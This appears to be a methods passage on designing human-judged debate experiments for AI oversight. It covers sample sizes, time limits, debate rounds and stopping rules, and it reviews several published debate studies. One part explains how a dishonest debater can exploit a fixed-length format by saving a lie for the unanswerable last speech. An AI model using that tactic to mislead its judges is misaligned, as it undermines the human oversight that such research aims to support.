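How many verdicts the trial needs depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose that accuracy is 84% without training and 90% with it, the gain that would follow if judges stopped losing debates through inattention. For the usual 80% chance of detecting this, the number of independent verdicts in each group is

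(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.06² ≈ 490

Verdicts from the same judge are not independent, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. The experimenter therefore multiplies this number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the reliability of a single verdict, about 0.025 on the 2023 estimates for human debate. With 20 verdicts per judge, the multiplier is about 1.48, so each group needs about 720 verdicts from 36 judges.

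The best number of verdicts per judge depends on how long it takes to train someone. The table assumes four hours of preparation per judge and nine minutes per verdict, roughly the minimum in Khan and colleagues' experiments:

| Verdicts per judge | Judges per group | Verdicts per group | Total hours per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 490 | 2,030 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 330 |
| 20 | 36 | 720 | 250 |
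| 40 | 24 | 970 | 240 |

Asking for 40 verdicts per judge saves almost no time compared with 20, and each judge needs twice as many stories. It also makes the result depend more on the estimate of ρ, which is very uncertain. If judges differ twice as much in skill as estimated, ρ would be about 0.1, and a trial with 20 verdicts per judge would need about 1,420 verdicts per group.

The transcripts should cover many questions, since a few misleading stories can dominate the result, as they may have done in the detective-story experiment. With 60 transcripts, each judge could read 20, and every transcript would receive 12 verdicts from each group. Before the trial starts, the experimenter should choose accuracy on the debates with new debaters as the main outcome. A probability score would show whether training also made the judges' confidence more accurate, and recording the time per verdict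 would show whether trained judges were more accurate only because they read more slowly.

Adding a test of each judge before training would double the number of test verdicts. Adjusting for the scores would reduce the number of judges needed by only about 11%, because twenty debates measure a person's skill so imprecisely. Such a test would be worthwhile mainly for finding out whether training helps weak judges more than strong ones.

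The experimenter should test both groups again several months later, with a third set of stories, new debaters and no feedback in between. The forecasting results give some reason to expect a lasting benefit, but judges may remember the instructions for only a few days. Some judges will drop out, and those who found the training tedious may drop out first. If a fifth leave, recruiting 45 judges per group would leave 36. The experimenter should invite everyone back, including people who didn't finish the training, and analyse them in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

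At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, preparing 72 judges and testing them twice would cost about $25,000 before fees. The retest would measure the remaining advantage to within about 4 points either way. That would probably be enough to detect the 6-point gain if all of it had lasted, but if only half had lasted, the retest probably couldn't distinguish it from no gain.

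## Time limits, debate length and when the judge may stop

However well trained the judges are, the experimenter still has to decide how long each debate will take them. There are four separate choices:

- how long the judge can look at the source text, if at all
- how long the judge has to read the arguments
- how many rounds or words the debate contains
- whether the judge decides when to stop, or every debate ends at the same point

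Longer time limits let a judge weigh the arguments more carefully, but they also make the judge less dependent on those arguments if the extra time goes to reading the source text.

### Ninety seconds with the story

Before the 2023 experiment, researchers at New York University had twice tried debate on questions from the same dataset, without success. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

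Judges could read the question and answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, at which point the whole story appeared. In one condition, judges saw only the story. In another, they also saw quotations that freelance writers had selected to support each answer. In the third, they saw the story, the quotations and a short written argument for each answer. When the 90 seconds ran out, all of this disappeared and judges had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

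The quotations improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best distractor. Judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

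At 250 words a minute, a person reads 375 words in 90 seconds. Two arguments of the maximum length, with the average number of full-length quotations, total about 375 words, which leaves judges no time to read the story.

Most judges didn't use all their time. The median judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds, and judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Extra time may still have helped, since the slower judges may have been struggling. The pay also rewarded speed. Judges earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer, so someone who was right 65% of the time would make about $25 an hour at one minute per question. Slowing down to 90 seconds would reduce that to $18 an hour, even if it raised accuracy to 75%.

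In a pilot with other judges, Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. None of the other debate experiments comes closer to testing time pressure. But the researchers don't say that they assigned the limits at random, and they introduced the longer ones in later rounds, when judges had more practice. Even the longest limit, two minutes, is very little time for a 5,000-word story.

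Twenty-one of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

### Five minutes and a counterargument

The writers in the first experiment did not reply to each other, so judges saw two separate cases. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counterargument to each side. It also recruited 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot.

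Michael and colleagues later described both experiments as giving judges 90 seconds with the story, but the second experiment allowed five minutes for each judgment. Its researchers based this limit on how long the better judges had taken in the pilot, so that even slow judgments would fit. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments. In a comparison condition, judges saw the story and quotations without any arguments.

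Judges answered on a seven-point scale with an option to abstain in the middle. The first payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and a later scheme raised this to 75%. The second judgments came out as follows:

| Abstaining pays below | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
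| 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments made a significant difference under either scheme. Under the second scheme, the share of right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges saw the counterarguments, but it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw no arguments. A second look at the story could explain both increases.

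Poorly written counterarguments are an unlikely explanation. In a sample the researchers checked, at least 85% clearly responded to the other side, and the average quality rating was above 7 out of 10. But some questions may have been unsuitable. For example, a question about the mood of a story can have two defensible answers, in which case more replies won't settle it.

### Why the 2023 experiment came out differently

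Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points. Their experiment differed from the earlier two in nearly every respect:

| | One-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes per judgment | Only what debaters quoted |
| Time to read arguments | The same 90 seconds | The same 5 minutes | Unlimited |
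| Rounds | 1 | 2 | Judge's choice, 2.7 on average |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Length of a speech | 500 characters, plus up to three quotations of 250 | The same for opening arguments | 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters and researchers |
| Debaters' incentive | Bonus for each judge persuaded | Bonus for each judge persuaded | Place on a leaderboard |
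| Judges | 194 online workers who had passed a reading test | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | The 19 people who also debated |
| Judges' incentive | Bonus for a right answer | Bonus that depended on confidence | Place on a leaderboard, with hourly pay |
| Form of the verdict | One of two answers | Seven-point scale with abstention | Probability |
| Choice of questions | Wrong answer had misled hurried readers or was the best distractor | Drawn from the one-turn experiment | Hard questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context |
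| Comparison | Story with or without quotations | Story with quotations | Consultancy |

Time alone doesn't explain the different results well. Judges in the two-turn experiment had more than three times as long as those in the one-turn experiment, and arguments still didn't help. The judges in 2023 had unlimited time with the debate but never saw the full story, so it is misleading to say they simply had more time.

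Access to the story probably mattered more. Judges in the two-turn experiment were right about 81% of the time without any arguments, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the earlier judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. Consistent with this, a person's accuracy with arguments in the one-turn experiment correlated better with their accuracy on the story alone (0.43) than with their accuracy on the story plus quotations (0.15). The main skill may have been searching the text quickly. However, these correlations are noisy because many workers gave few answers.

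The earlier experiments tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while the 2023 experiment tested whether two opponents are better than one adviser. Both findings could therefore be true of the same debates. The 2023 judges might have done just as well with only the quotations from each debate. An experimenter could test this without running new debates by showing new judges only the quotations from finished transcripts.

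The judge's questions are a less convincing explanation, because Khan and colleagues also hid the story from judges and found that they did equally well whether or not they could ask questions.

### Whether more rounds help

Every debate in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues had three rounds and at most 900 words. Some of the judges thought more rounds would be useful, but they had never seen a debate with more than three.

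The best comparison of debate lengths used an AI judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about hidden stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments with hidden stories. In a two-turn debate, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge was just as accurate when the debate ended after the opening speeches.

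In the same experiment, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Accuracy was 72% when the researchers ran one consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's confidence across the two. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. With full debate, it was 77%. Most of the gain over a single consultant therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers, and little from the debaters' replies to each other.

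Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit from reading refutations. Poor refutations would be unsurprising from such a small model, and one published transcript contains a quotation that repeats the same few words dozens of times. Stronger debaters might make the second turn worthwhile, and a human judge might use it better.

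One-turn debates can be informative when the judge cannot see the story, so the lack of replies may not have been the problem with the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues.

Adding rounds to a debate usually adds words too, and either could change judges' accuracy. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could have some judges read three rounds of 150 words per debater and others read a single round of 450. If the three-round group were more accurate, the likely reason would be that debaters could reply to each other.

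### When it pays to continue

Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate after any round and deducted 0.05 points for each decision to continue. Under their logarithmic scoring rule, a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect this score before the deduction:

0.90 log₂(0.90) + 0.10 log₂(0.10) ≈ −0.469

At 92%, the expected score is −0.402. The improvement of 0.067 is larger than the penalty for a round, so the team thought judges would keep going until they were very confident or expected to learn nothing more.

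Deciding when to stop is harder in practice because a well-calibrated judge cannot expect another round to make them more confident. A judge who expected the next round to raise their confidence from 90% to 92% should already say 92%. Another round is valuable because it might change the judge's mind substantially in either direction.

Suppose a judge is 90% confident, and the next round will raise that to 96% five times out of six and lower it to 60% the rest of the time. The judge's average confidence stays at 90%, but the expected score improves by about 0.105. That is more than the 0.05 penalty for another round, so the judge should continue. If the round will instead take the judge to 94% four times out of five and to 74% otherwise, the gain is only 0.042, and the judge should stop. Above about 99.4% confidence, even a round that settled the question completely would gain the judge less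 than 0.05.

Overconfident judges will therefore stop too soon. A judge who claims 95% confidence expects to gain at most 0.29 points from settling the question. If such verdicts are right only 88% of the time, as they were in the human debates, the actual average gain would be about 0.58 points.

In human debates, each round improved the judge's score by an average of 0.09 points before the deduction, which was more than the deduction itself. In the other three conditions, the average improvement was 0.01 points or less. These averages are not enough to determine when a judge should have stopped, since the first round of a debate may improve the score much more than the fourth.

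### Stopping too early

In six of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round. In two more, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately. If all eight verdicts had been correct, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%.

Stopping after the first round is particularly risky because neither debater has replied to the other. A judge who stops right after changing sides takes a similar risk, because neither debater has responded to the reasoning behind the change.

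Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule did not take into account. But their error labels can't be used to measure how much harm early stopping did, because they leave out the debates in which judges stopped after one round and were right. Even if those debates were included, comparing short debates with long ones would be misleading. Judges tend to stop early when the answer seems obvious, so short debates may have high accuracy even if some of them should have continued.

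The team proposed making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after a change of sides. Alternatively, experimenters could increase the reward for being right. The team tested neither. Khan et al., Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Liu et al. all fixed the debate length for everyone. This prevents judges from stopping after one round, but it doesn't show whether a compulsory round improves verdicts.

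The experimenter should not deduct the usual 0.05 for compulsory rounds, because a judge whose opinion has shifted slightly might hide the shift to avoid the deduction. The number of compulsory rounds also needs an upper limit, or a judge who changes sides every round could never finish.

To test whether another round would improve verdicts, the software could refuse a random selection of judges' requests to stop. Judges would state a probability when they ask to stop and another after the extra round. If that round corrected 5% of verdicts and spoiled 1%, about 290 extended debates would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting the same improvement by comparing separate groups, with accuracies of 84% and 88%, would take nearly 1,200 debates per group. Judges would have to know that the software might grant their request, so that they take the first probability seriously.

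### Who should end the debate

If the number of rounds is fixed, a dishonest debater can save a lie for the final speech, which nobody can answer. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended debates, where the judge may always ask for another round, so debaters have to expect a reply.

In pilots without questions from the judge, the debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who didn't.

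Liu and colleagues kept the debate length fixed but prohibited new evidence in the rebuttals, which were the last speeches. This limits what a debater can hold back until the end, although a misleading interpretation in the final speech still goes unanswered. Another option is to require at least two rounds and then end the debate at a point the debaters can't predict.

### Minimum reading times

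Online participants may stop reading long before the debate ends. Liu and colleagues showed judges one turn at a time and made them wait for a countdown, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, before they could open the next. The countdowns for a whole debate totalled 61 to 83 seconds, which implies about 610 to 830 words.

This speed is well above the usual range for silent reading, which the researchers give as 200 to 400 words a minute. They chose it to stop people from clicking straight through. A separate rule excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, so a judge who moved on as soon as each countdown ended would finish the debate but be left out of the analysis. To be included, a judge had to spend more than about 92 seconds on the shortest debate and 125 on the longest.

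The speed limit removed 29 of the 400 participants, while the question about the story removed two. The researchers acknowledge that the limit was not in their preregistered plan, which mentioned comprehension and attention checks without defining them. A speed limit of 400 is reasonable, but an experimenter who chooses a limit after seeing the data could, even unintentionally, favour a particular result. Registering the limit in advance prevents this, and reporting the results with and without the excluded people shows whether the exclusions change them.

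Nothing in this design tests whether reading more slowly improves verdicts, because everyone had the same countdowns.

### What to fix, measure and report

The experimenter should first decide whether judges can see the source text. If they can, one group should answer with the text alone and another with the text and quotations, as in the 2022 experiments. Hourly pay is safer than pay per verdict, which can push judges to hurry even when they have been given no time limit.

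Software can record the time spent on each turn and let judges enter a probability after every round. In debates of fixed length, these probabilities show how accurate the same judges would have been if the debate had ended sooner. The probabilities cannot show this when judges choose when to stop, because only the harder or less settled debates reach the later rounds.

A report should give the time limit, the median time judges took, and the number who ran out of time. If judges could stop early, it should also give the number of right and wrong verdicts after each round, including the first.

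An experimenter can test whether time itself matters by giving all judges the same finished transcripts and randomly assigning time limits. A 900-word debate takes about three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a two-minute limit would force most people to skim, while ten minutes would let them reread the important parts. About 220 verdicts under each limit would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, the same as when comparing two groups of judges.
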